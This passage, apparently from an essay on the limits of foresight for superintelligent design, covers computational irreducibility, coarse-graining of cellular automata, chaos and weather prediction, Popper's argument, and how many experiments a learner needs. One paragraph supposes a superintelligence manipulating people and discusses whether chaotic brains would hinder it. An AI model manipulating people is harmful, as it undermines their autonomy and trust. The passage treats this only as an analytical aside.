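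To see whether AI could find such pockets by itself, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network saw the top half of each pattern and had to continue it. It did well where the pattern was simple, but where the pattern was complicated it usually got the outline right and the details wrong. He left open whether longer training would lead to more discoveries. One small network trained on one automaton is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could find, but it does illustrate that some parts of a system can be easier to predict than others.

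Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that there will always be more to invent and discover, because no finite amount of automation can use up the supply of irreducible computations. He also argues that no set of rules can guarantee that an AI will "never do anything bad" once its behaviour, or that of its surroundings, is irreducible. The AI's makers could be sure of particular reducible features, but in general they would have to expect surprises.

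### What is proved and what is conjectured

Rule 110, another of the 256, is universal, which means that, given a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Tabatabaei Ghomi credits Matthew Cook with proving this. Because rule 110 is universal, it is subject to the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop.

Alan Turing showed that no single method solves the halting problem for all programs. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to all properties of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

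These theorems show that no method works for every program, because a program can be built to defeat any given method. They do not imply that a program chosen in advance will be hard to predict. One that only prints "hello" and stops is perfectly predictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that the halting problem is compatible with a collection of methods, each reliable for a broad class of programs. The theorems also assume unlimited time. Whether a program will delete a file within its first million steps is always decidable, because someone can run it for that many steps in a sealed-off copy of the system and check whether it does.

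Some computations have no shortcuts. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result of the 1960s, shows that no method can take an arbitrary program and always find out what it does in a given number of steps without doing a comparable amount of work. But this again concerns one method for all programs. Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, is universal like rule 110, yet programmers can often run it much faster than step by step. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, describes how Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm does this by storing blocks of squares with their futures and looking up the future when a block recurs.

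No one has proved that rule 30, the case Wolfram cites most, is irreducible. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the middle column. One is whether the column ever becomes periodic. It does not do so in the first billion steps, and *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that stays one colour for ever, but describes the general question as open. Another prize is for showing that finding the $n$th square of the column takes an amount of work at least proportional to $n$. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) points out that any method needing fewer than $n^2$ updates would be of interest, so proving the lower bound in the prize question would still leave room for a very large shortcut.

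Claims that natural processes are irreducible have even less support. Wolfram extends his conjecture to natural processes because he regards them as computations much like cellular automata, but Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that both the conjecture and the extension are open to objection. Most of the natural processes that people call irreducible have not been proved to be so, and often there is no agreed set of exact rules to prove anything about.

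It is also hard to say what a proof of irreducibility would have to show. Defining an irreducible process as the fastest route to its own outcome only works if there is a fastest route. Zenil and colleagues cite a theorem by Manuel Blum that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every algorithm that solves them there is another that is significantly faster. They favour a more modest reading of Wolfram, in which "irreducible" means only that nobody knows a shortcut.

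On that reading, a process can stop being irreducible when somebody discovers a shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi suggests that before anyone had invented trigonometry, following a pendulum swing by swing was arguably the only way to work out its position. Now a short formula gives its position at any moment. Problems that experts rely on being hard can also turn out to be easier than they presumed. In 2022 the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate in the US competition for encryption that would resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

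### The coarse-graining experiment

Even if a process has no shortcut, its rough behavior may still be predictable. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. This is an example of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and ignoring its fine detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

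They cut the row into blocks of $N$ squares and replaced each block with one coarse square, whose colour depends on the pattern inside the block. The attempt succeeds if some other automaton, running on the coarse squares alone, keeps in step with the original. Let $C(a)$ be the coarse version of a row $a$, let $f_A^{N}$ stand for $N$ steps of the original automaton, and let $f_B$ stand for one step of the coarse one. The condition is

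$$C\big(f_A^{N}(a)\big) = f_B\big(C(a)\big) \quad \text{for every starting row } a.$$

Running the original automaton and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and then running the coarse automaton. When this holds, someone who cares only about the coarse squares can ignore the fine ones from the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match for every starting row, so a coarse rule that is right 99 per cent of the time would fail.

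To test blocks of three, Israeli and Goldenfeld worked out what three steps of a rule do to the middle block of each of the 512 possible strips of nine squares. A colouring fails if two strips that look the same when blurred lead to middle blocks that look different. The eight possible blocks can be coloured black and white in 254 ways, leaving out the two that make everything one colour. For blocks of four there are 65,534 ways. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, explains that they tried all of these. They also looked for schemes with more colours, by treating two blocks as identical and then merging whatever other blocks consistency required.

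They managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules, including many that look random. This is less impressive than it sounds because the coarse automaton can be just as complicated as the original. Rule 105, for example, reduces to rule 150, which is about equally complex. For rule 110, the scheme they found for blocks of six squares merges only two of the 64 possible blocks.

Rule 146 is a better example. It makes a new square black if the three squares above it are 001, 100 or 111, where 1 is black, and the resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the squares into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse square, which was black only when all three of its squares were black. The coarse automaton is rule 128, under which a square is black only if all three squares above it are black, so every black region next to a white one shrinks at a constant rate until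 it disappears.

This reduction can be checked by hand. Three black squares in a row depend on five squares in the row above, which contain three overlapping patterns, and each of those patterns must be 001, 100 or 111. If the leftmost is 001, the next begins with 01, which none of the three patterns does. If the leftmost is 100, the next can only be 001, and the one after that begins with 01. So all five squares must be black. By the same reasoning, the row before that must have seven black squares, and the one before that nine, which is three black blocks side by side.

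Anyone can therefore work out how long a solid black region will last under rule 146 without simulating the rest of the pattern. This is foresight about a process that may well be irreducible, though nobody has proved that it is. The foresight is very limited, because long black runs are rare in a random row, and the coarse picture soon turns white while the underlying squares keep changing.

The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of them that swap left and right or black and white. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they only lacked computing power, but they did not know whether there was a deeper obstacle. Zenil and colleagues think that coarse-graining could predict rule 30 at most a few steps ahead.

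Rule 110 reduces to a predictable rule, but only in a trivial sense. It never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If blocks of five squares with that pattern count as black and all others as white, the coarse row is white from the first step onwards, as it is under rule 0, which turns every square white. This prediction is correct but nearly worthless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. They looked for a better example and found one in a 14-colour universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Some entries in its rule table are left open. If these are filled in so that a square keeps its colour, the automaton reduces to a four-colour one in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the more complicated activity around them.

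Israeli and Goldenfeld tested thousands of random rules and infer that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. They could not prove this, and many of those descriptions may be as empty as the one for rule 110. But one of their examples shows, without any search, that an irreducible system can have a predictable part. The example is an automaton with two layers that never affect each other, one following rule 110 and the other rule 128. The whole is as irreducible as rule 110, but the second layer is easy to predict. We have to check case by case whether the predictable part of a system is the part that anyone cares about.

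### Prediction short of perfection

Wolfram defines irreducibility by comparing numbers of steps, but he never says exactly how to count them. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore examines what each possible definition would rule out.

If irreducibility is a case of the halting problem, it rules out any single method that works in all cases. Other definitions compare how fast the work grows as the process gets longer, and guarantee only that nobody can predict the outcome faster than the process reaches it in the very long run. In one example with bacteria, the crude method of adding one for every division is faster for the first ten generations than an inefficient program whose work grows much more slowly.

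Another definition equates irreducible processes with NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an efficient method that always gives the exact answer. One example is the travelling salesman problem, where trying every route through 100 towns would take any conceivable computer longer than the age of the universe. Yet good approximate routes are easy to find. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an experiment in which an amoeba found some, and the time it took grew only in proportion to the size of the problem.

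On each of these readings, irreducibility rules out only prediction that must hold for every case, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision. No scientific prediction meets that standard. Forecasters instead measure success by degrees, for instance with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect record to 2 for the worst possible one. Suppose it rains ten days in a row, and two forecasters each predict rain on six of those days and no rain on the other four. If one is always 60 per cent confident and the other always 90 per cent confident, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.66. The second score is worse because that forecaster was overconfident.

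Tabatabaei Ghomi argues against philosophers such as Mark Bedau, who used irreducibility to explain why some phenomena seem to be more than the sum of their parts. The argument works equally well against the claim that irreducibility makes design impossible. But it does not show that useful approximate predictions exist for any particular system, and nobody has found one for the middle column of rule 30. Approximation also helps with some questions more than others. A bridge is still good if its engineer misjudged its strength by 1 per cent, but one wrong instruction may cause a program to erase the disk.

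### Choosing designs that are easy to predict

A designer usually needs to know only that a variant will stay within certain bounds, not every state it will pass through. The builder of a steam boiler cannot track the steam's molecules but can fit a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Similarly, someone worried only that solid black regions might grow under rule 146 could approve the rule after the short argument about five squares, without predicting anything else about it.

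Designers can also choose to build things that are easy to predict. The halting problem arises for programs in general, but a programmer who uses only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin will write programs that always stop. That programmer does not need to solve the halting problem. Wolfram observes that engineers have traditionally picked systems whose behaviour they could readily foresee. The second step of the argument against design is that a mind cannot foresee which variants work better. That would often be false for a mind that chose systems as these engineers do.

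The objection is that the most capable variants may lie outside the predictable class. Wolfram says that the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make a system reducible, "which means it can't make use of the full power of computation". Taken literally, this restriction is less severe than it seems. Any computation that finishes within a known time limit has an equivalent that uses only counted loops, which always stop, so requiring a guarantee of stopping rules out nothing that anyone could wait for. But someone can know that a program will stop without knowing whether it will do anything useful.

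A more serious difficulty is that people want capable systems because those systems can do what their designers cannot. If the builder of a chess program could foresee its every move, the builder would play as well as the program. The builder can still predict that the program will win, since winning is a coarse property of a game, but confidence in that prediction comes largely from watching the program, or others like it, play. In cases like this, a designer can predict the coarse outcome only because somebody has already run trials.

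Wolfram's account of neural networks suggests that much of what they can do requires only reducible computation. In most such networks, data pass through once from input to output, which he considers too shallow to be irreducible. He suspects that a system like ChatGPT, which feeds its own text back in as it writes, is formally universal, but in 2023 he thought that in practice its computations were nearly all shallow. It could still write a passable essay. Models have since come to rely more on long written reasoning, which Sunehag lists among the things that improve their performance on problems with many steps, so deeper computation probably now contributes more to their abilities.

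Shallow computation can also be hard to predict. A network may need only a hundred or so layers of arithmetic to produce an answer, and its designers may still have no idea what the answer will be until they run it. A designer that wants predictable variants therefore has to look for ones it can understand, and a small number of steps does not guarantee that.

These theorems don't show how much a civilization would lose by keeping to designs it understands, which is an empirical question. The loss would matter most if there were competitors. Leitl expected a future full of rival entities. In such a future, those that accepted unpredictable designs might overtake the cautious ones. A singleton could improve more slowly because it would have no rivals to overtake it.

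Even where no shortcut exists, irreducibility by itself requires the designer only to compute the variant's behavior step by step, not to test it in the world. Zenil and colleagues note that a faster computer can get ahead of an irreducible process by performing the same steps in less time. Someone filling in one square of rule 30 per second would need more than 30,000 years to reach row one million, while a computer filling in a billion per second would need about 17 minutes. A designer with enough computing power could therefore simulate a thousand candidate machines and build only one.

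When the variant is a program, simulating it exactly means running it, so the precautions have to apply to what the program can reach while it runs. For anything else, the simulation must start from the right rules and initial state. These fit on a single line for rule 30, but someone has to measure them first for a storm or an economy.

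## Chaos and the limits of measurement

Even with unlimited computing power, no one could forecast a storm far ahead, because the calculation starts from measurements, and every measurement is slightly wrong. In many systems, small errors do little harm. An engineer who mismeasures a beam's thickness by one part in a thousand will misjudge its strength by a few parts in a thousand. But in a chaotic system, the error keeps multiplying until the forecast is no better than a guess.

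### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error $\varepsilon_0$, and the error then grows exponentially:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

The constant $\lambda$, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of size $\Delta$, the forecast stays useful until time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

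The prediction horizon is the time an initial error takes to grow to the largest error a forecaster can tolerate. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially at a rate $\lambda$, so the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error. Better measurement therefore lengthens it very slowly, with each tenfold improvement adding the same amount of time, $(\ln 10)/\lambda$. If the initial error is a ten-thousandth of the tolerable error, doubling the horizon requires measuring ten thousand times more accurately.

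*You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analyzes a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gaps $L$ between them are 5 cm. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart, the disk's curvature means they strike it where the surface differs in direction by at least $d/R$, so they bounce off in directions that differ by at least $2d/R$. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least $2Ld/R$ apart, which is five times the original distance.

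An error therefore grows at least fivefold with each collision. An error of a micrometre reaches a centimetre in about six collisions, since $5^6$ is 15,625. Measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about four collisions. An error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 collisions, which is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk might miss the disk altogether.

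Heninger treats the width of an atom as the finest precision possible, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. This limit is too strict for anything as heavy as a pinball. In principle, an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could start within about $10^{-17}$ metres of its intended position. But those seven extra digits of precision would extend the prediction by only about ten collisions, so the correction hardly affects the argument.

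*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, reports the same pattern for a simple formula: square the current number and subtract 1.9. When the starting number is 0.5, an error of $10^{-10}$ ruins the forecast after 49 steps, and an error a million times smaller ruins it after 74. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only modestly better than people at planning. That does not follow, because a slightly longer horizon can be a large advantage. The paper's own example is a machine that could dominate trading by predicting the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

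### Ceilings for any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine a mind with unlimited thinking power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such a mind could not improve on a person at tic-tac-toe, because people already play it almost perfectly. Heninger and Johnson argue that other tasks, including predicting chaotic systems, are too hard for any intelligence to do well. Uncertainty in these predictions comes from faulty measurement, but also from theories applied outside the conditions where they were tested, rounding in computers, outside forces, and heat and quantum effects at small scales. A superintelligence could reduce some of this uncertainty but not all of it, and chaos would magnify the rest.

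Heninger and Johnson are most interested in the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic disturbances until they affect what a person does. If it does, even a superintelligence would find people harder to manipulate, because it could not always predict how they would respond.

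They also concede that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the motion is not. For example, the number the formula above produces always stays between −2 and 2. That may be enough for a designer who, like the builder of the steam boiler, only has to keep a system within bounds.

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics are unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. A designer could not rely on long-run averages if a machine had to work in such surroundings. How often that would happen is an empirical question.

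### How far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts may have a maximum length however good the measurements are, whereas the formula for the horizon implies that good enough measurements would allow a forecast of any length. Errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, and then spread to the large ones. Suppose that halving the size of the smallest feature a forecaster can measure adds a day to the forecast, the next halving adds half a day, the next a quarter, and so on. The total gain stays below two days, however many halvings follow. Some researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect, and meteorologists have long put the resulting limit on actual weather forecasts at about two weeks.

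Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). One earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of records, which is a reason to be wary of confident claims that something cannot be predicted.

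Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used one of these networks, GraphCast, to find out how long a forecast could last with a better starting state. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they used their knowledge of the weather that followed to adjust the starting state in small steps until GraphCast's forecast matched that weather as closely as possible. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in such data. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. They adjusted another set of 61 forecasts over 32 days, using more precise arithmetic, and these stayed useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days.

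Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the starting states, so this was not foresight. The result would still be evidence against the two-week limit if the adjusted states were closer to the true state of the atmosphere. But the adjustments might have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

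In their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the known outcome. In ten-day forecasts from 36 starting dates, this cut the error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when they adjusted the starting state. A closer match with the real weather therefore doesn't show whether the original error came from the measurements or the model. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Under that rule, the new starting states on their own reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit.

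Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the networks forecast well partly because their training data leave out the small, fast features in which errors grow quickest. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them with about one-seventh of the error of an identical network trained on the full data. Within the first network, errors also grew at about one-eighth of the true rate. Coarse-graining helps because the forecast horizon is inversely proportional to the growth rate $\lambda$, but increases only logarithmically with the precision of measurement. The fast variables still disturb the real system, so the horizon of actual forecasts may not increase by the full factor of eight.

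Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its versions move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for 2.0 days, and small errors grow much faster in the one-hour version. But the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate, which may explain part of the difference.

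A network can forecast well and still not show accurately how uncertain its forecasts are. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared 50 forecasts from each of four AI models, all starting from the weather of 26 June 2021. In every model the differences between forecasts spread from small features to large ones, as they should. But the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. Chen and colleagues used only one starting date, but earlier studies of other networks found the same weakness. Such models are therefore unreliable evidence on whether the two-week limit exists, and the experiments so far have neither confirmed nor overturned it.

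### Controlling what nobody can predict

Critics of the argument from chaos reply, much as Yudkowsky did about the no-free-lunch theorems, that it would rule out human success too. People already plan in a chaotic world by relying on its regular parts. How much better a more intelligent mind could plan depends on how much regularity remains for it to find, which chaos theory does not determine. This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence would be only modestly better at planning, but it does not address Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that performance on particular tasks has a ceiling.

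The critics add that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, can swing chaotically. But if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it will stand upright and return there after a small push. The condition is simplest for a single pendulum of length $l$, which stands on its head if

$$a\omega > \sqrt{2gl},$$

where $a$ is how far the pivot moves either way, $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of vibrations per second, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 10 cm rod and a pivot that moves 1 cm either way, about 22 vibrations a second are enough. The operator does not need to know where the pendulum is at any moment.

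Frequent correction also works. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball after every collision and nudge it back to within a micrometre of its planned path. The error would grow to about five micrometres by the next collision, and the next nudge would reduce it again, however long the game lasted. The player would need to predict the ball's path only as far as the next correction. This would require continual observation of the ball, but not selection among variants.

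Heninger notes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and send it back. A LessWrong commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually looks like this, because it is foolish to get into situations that demand genius when you can avoid them.

A designer, unlike a player, can rebuild the table so that errors do not grow. Between two flat parallel walls, balls on parallel paths remain parallel, and an error of a micrometre is still a micrometre after a thousand bounces. Digital computers are similarly designed to control errors. Their circuits pull each voltage back to one of two levels, so small disturbances die out. The designer of a mind made of software can therefore copy its starting state exactly, and can arrange for two runs with the same inputs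 to give the same result. If the inputs are known, chaos does not prevent anyone from predicting such a mind by running a copy.

The ceilings still matter for those inputs. A designer chooses the machine but rarely the weather, markets or rivals it will encounter, and correction works only if somebody can observe and act in time. Suppose two programs for planning a farm's crops differ only in how well they would cope with next summer's weather. No designer can say which will do better next summer, though a good one might say which will do better on average over fifty summers, if the climate's statistics hold steady. Trying both programs for a year would not settle which is better either, because the winner might have done better only because of that year's weather. Chaos makes prediction harder and also makes a single trial less informative.

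### Systems that are supposed to defy modelling

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the much stronger claim that some systems are so complex that nobody will ever have an adequate model of them. They count all organisms, and even all of inanimate nature, among these systems. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because computers can only run mathematical models and nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence.

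Their formal argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one very long run equals the average over many separate runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all possible outcomes rises by 5 per cent a round, but a player who wins one round and loses the next is left with $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ of the original wealth. After 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky outcomes have raised the average about 130-fold, while the typical player has lost more than 99 per cent of their wealth.

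Landgrebe and Smith point out that a machine trained on past data has no guarantee of doing well if a non-ergodic process produced the data, because the future may not resemble the past. This is true, but a forecast can be useful without a guarantee. Even in the gamble, a player who understands the odds can choose to stake only a quarter of their wealth each round. A win then multiplies their wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so a typical player gains about 1.25 per cent every two rounds. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. But the atmosphere is a real complex system by their own definition, and people usefully forecast it more than a week ahead.

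Landgrebe and Smith allow that partial models can work for limited purposes, and they don't deny that a computer could simulate a brain if somebody supplied the right equations and starting state. They argue that nobody could measure the state of some $10^{26}$ interacting particles and everything around them. But a designer seldom needs a model of a system's total behaviour. They also say that human brains respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, coping with a complex system does not require a complete model of it, and they need a further reason why a machine could not cope too.

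Their thesis that no machine can ever have general intelligence does not help Leitl, even though evolution produced brains without any model of them. If the thesis is true, there will be no civilization of artificial minds, and so no question of how it should improve itself.

### Predicting future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that foresight would be limited even in a world without chaos. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people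 would later learn about growing food.

Popper's reason for the claim about science was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that anyone who had known in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have had the knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery. Popper found this argument convincing but did not consider it a logical proof. He said he had a separate proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

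If Popper is right, no mind can completely plan its own future improvements, because the plan would have to contain discoveries that the mind has not yet made. Publishing a forecast can also make it fail. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx's prediction of their downfall and change their practices to prevent it.

Popper's argument allows many other predictions. He accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. A scientist who doesn't know the answer to a question can still predict that an experiment will answer it, and a teacher can often predict what a pupil is about to discover. Popper's proof concerns a predictor's own results, so it doesn't rule out a more advanced mind foreseeing the discoveries of a less advanced one.

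The argument also does not favour trial over calculation. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, but cannot know the result before doing the calculation. A civilization that made every discovery by calculation would be just as unable to predict its discoveries as one that made them all by trial and error.

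## How many trials an ideal learner needs

Calculation alone cannot answer every question, however fast the computer. The colour of a square in row one million of rule 30 follows from the rule and the first row, so anyone who knows both can find it with enough computing power. Other questions can't be answered from what the thinker already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper cannot have bought six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. If the shopper bought some of each fruit, unlimited thought could list the four possible baskets but could not identify the right one, which a look in the bag would reveal.

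Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence doesn't settle what we should believe. It matters to a designer only if the best action depends on which of the remaining hypotheses is true. A bag that holds nine pieces of fruit is big enough for any of the four baskets, so someone who only has to bring a bag needs no more evidence.

Questions about causes usually affect what to do. Suppose children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, or aggressive children may like violent games. Banning the games would calm the playground in the first case but not in the second, and more records of the same kind would not show which is true. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal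 models, observational data alone do not determine what would happen if somebody intervened. To find out, someone has to intervene, for instance by deciding at random which children get the games.

A mind with a good prior could guess which of the hypotheses is right, but only new evidence could confirm the guess. So even a superintelligence would need some observations, though its intelligence would greatly affect how many.

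### The information in a test

Suppose a program worked last month and fails today, and its programmers made 1,024 changes in between, one of which broke it. If they undo the changes one at a time and rerun the program after each, they will need about 512 runs on average to find the faulty change. They could instead start by testing the version from halfway through the changes. If that version fails, the faulty change is in the earlier half; otherwise, it is in the later half. Each run halves the number of changes left to check, so ten runs are enough ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

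No programmer, however intelligent, can guarantee finding the faulty change in fewer than ten yes/no tests. Nine tests can give only $2^9 = 512$ different sets of answers, so some changes would produce identical answers. The average can't fall below ten either if all the changes are equally likely to be at fault. More generally, as *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) notes, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

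Information theory explains the gap between 10 and 512. If a test will come out "yes" with probability $p$, and its answer is reliable, it yields on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is greatest, at exactly one bit, when the two answers are equally likely. The first test in the one-at-a-time search has only one chance in 1,024 of exposing the culprit, so it yields about 0.011 bits. The programmers could have predicted its result almost with certainty, and so they learn almost nothing from it.

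In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by the information they are likely to yield, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. In the current version of this method, described in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), the researcher starts with a prior over the hypotheses and a simulator of the results each possible experiment might give under a given hypothesis. The researcher then calculates how much each experiment would reduce the uncertainty on average, and runs the one that would reduce it most. A mind with more computing power could compare more experiments before running any. It would be using foresight to choose its experiments well, but it would still be running them.

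Halving works only if someone can devise tests that split the hypotheses evenly. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) studies the strategy of always choosing the test that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, and gives a condition under which this strategy needs only a constant times $\log N$ tests for $N$ hypotheses. A combination lock with 1,024 settings does not meet the condition, because each failed attempt rules out only one setting, so opening it takes about 512 attempts on average.

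Unreliable tests also raise the number of trials needed. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that a search among $n$ candidates with noisy answers needs at least about $\log n$ answers divided by the information in each one. If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the search for the broken change would take about 19 runs instead of 10. If four in ten are wrong, each carries at most 0.029 bits, and the search would take about 340 runs. Running a program 19 times may take a minute, but testing a program that plans a farm's crops 19 times would take 19 years if each trial has to wait for the next harvest.

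Well-designed experiments can test many things at once. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) ask how many experiments are needed to find which of $N$ variables directly influence which others. A researcher who randomizes one variable at a time may need $N-1$ experiments, or 1,023 for 1,024 variables, while one who can randomize any number together needs at most $\log_2 N + 1$, or 11.

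Eleven trials are enough. The learner gives every variable a different ten-digit binary label. In the first experiment, it randomizes all the variables whose first digit is 1, in the second all those whose second digit is 1, and so on for all ten digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes one of them and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the randomized variable influences the other. The eleventh trial is observation without intervention, which shows which pairs are directly linked. Together, these results give the direction of every link.

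If each experiment can randomize only 64 of the 1,024 variables, the number of experiments needed rises from 11 to 63. These counts assume no hidden variables, no feedback loops and no sampling bias. Each experiment is a whole study, large enough that chance doesn't affect its result, so 11 experiments might involve many thousands of subjects.

A test can, however, have more than two possible results. A gauge with 1,024 possible readings provides up to ten bits per reading, and a camera provides far more. The lower limit therefore applies to the information a learner must collect, and only indirectly to the number of experiments. A learner that extracts more information from each result needs fewer experiments, up to the point where it extracts everything each result contains.

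### Choosing again and again

The programmers can stop once they have found the broken change, but many choices recur. A hospital with two treatments has to pick one for every new patient, and each choice treats someone and adds evidence about the treatments. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) worked out how much experimenting such choices require. Statisticians call this kind of repeated choice the multi-armed bandit problem, after an imaginary slot machine with several arms, though Lai and Robbins considered clinical trials a worthier setting.

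Suppose treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 50 per cent, but the hospital does not know this. If it tries each treatment once and then always uses whichever has the higher recorded cure rate so far, there is a 20 per cent chance ($0.4 \times 0.5$) that the first patient on A stays ill and the first on B recovers. A's recorded rate is then zero and B's can never fall to zero, so the hospital uses B for ever. Over a million patients, about 100,000 fewer would be cured than if it had used A.

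The hospital avoids this only if it keeps exploring, which means sometimes using the treatment that currently looks worse. Lai and Robbins consider policies that are good whatever the true cure rates are, in the sense that the number of wrong choices grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds $T$. (This excludes the policy of always using B, which is perfect if B happens to be better and terrible otherwise.) They proved that in the long run, every such policy must try the worse option at least about

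$$\frac{\ln T}{D}\ \text{times, where}\quad D = p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

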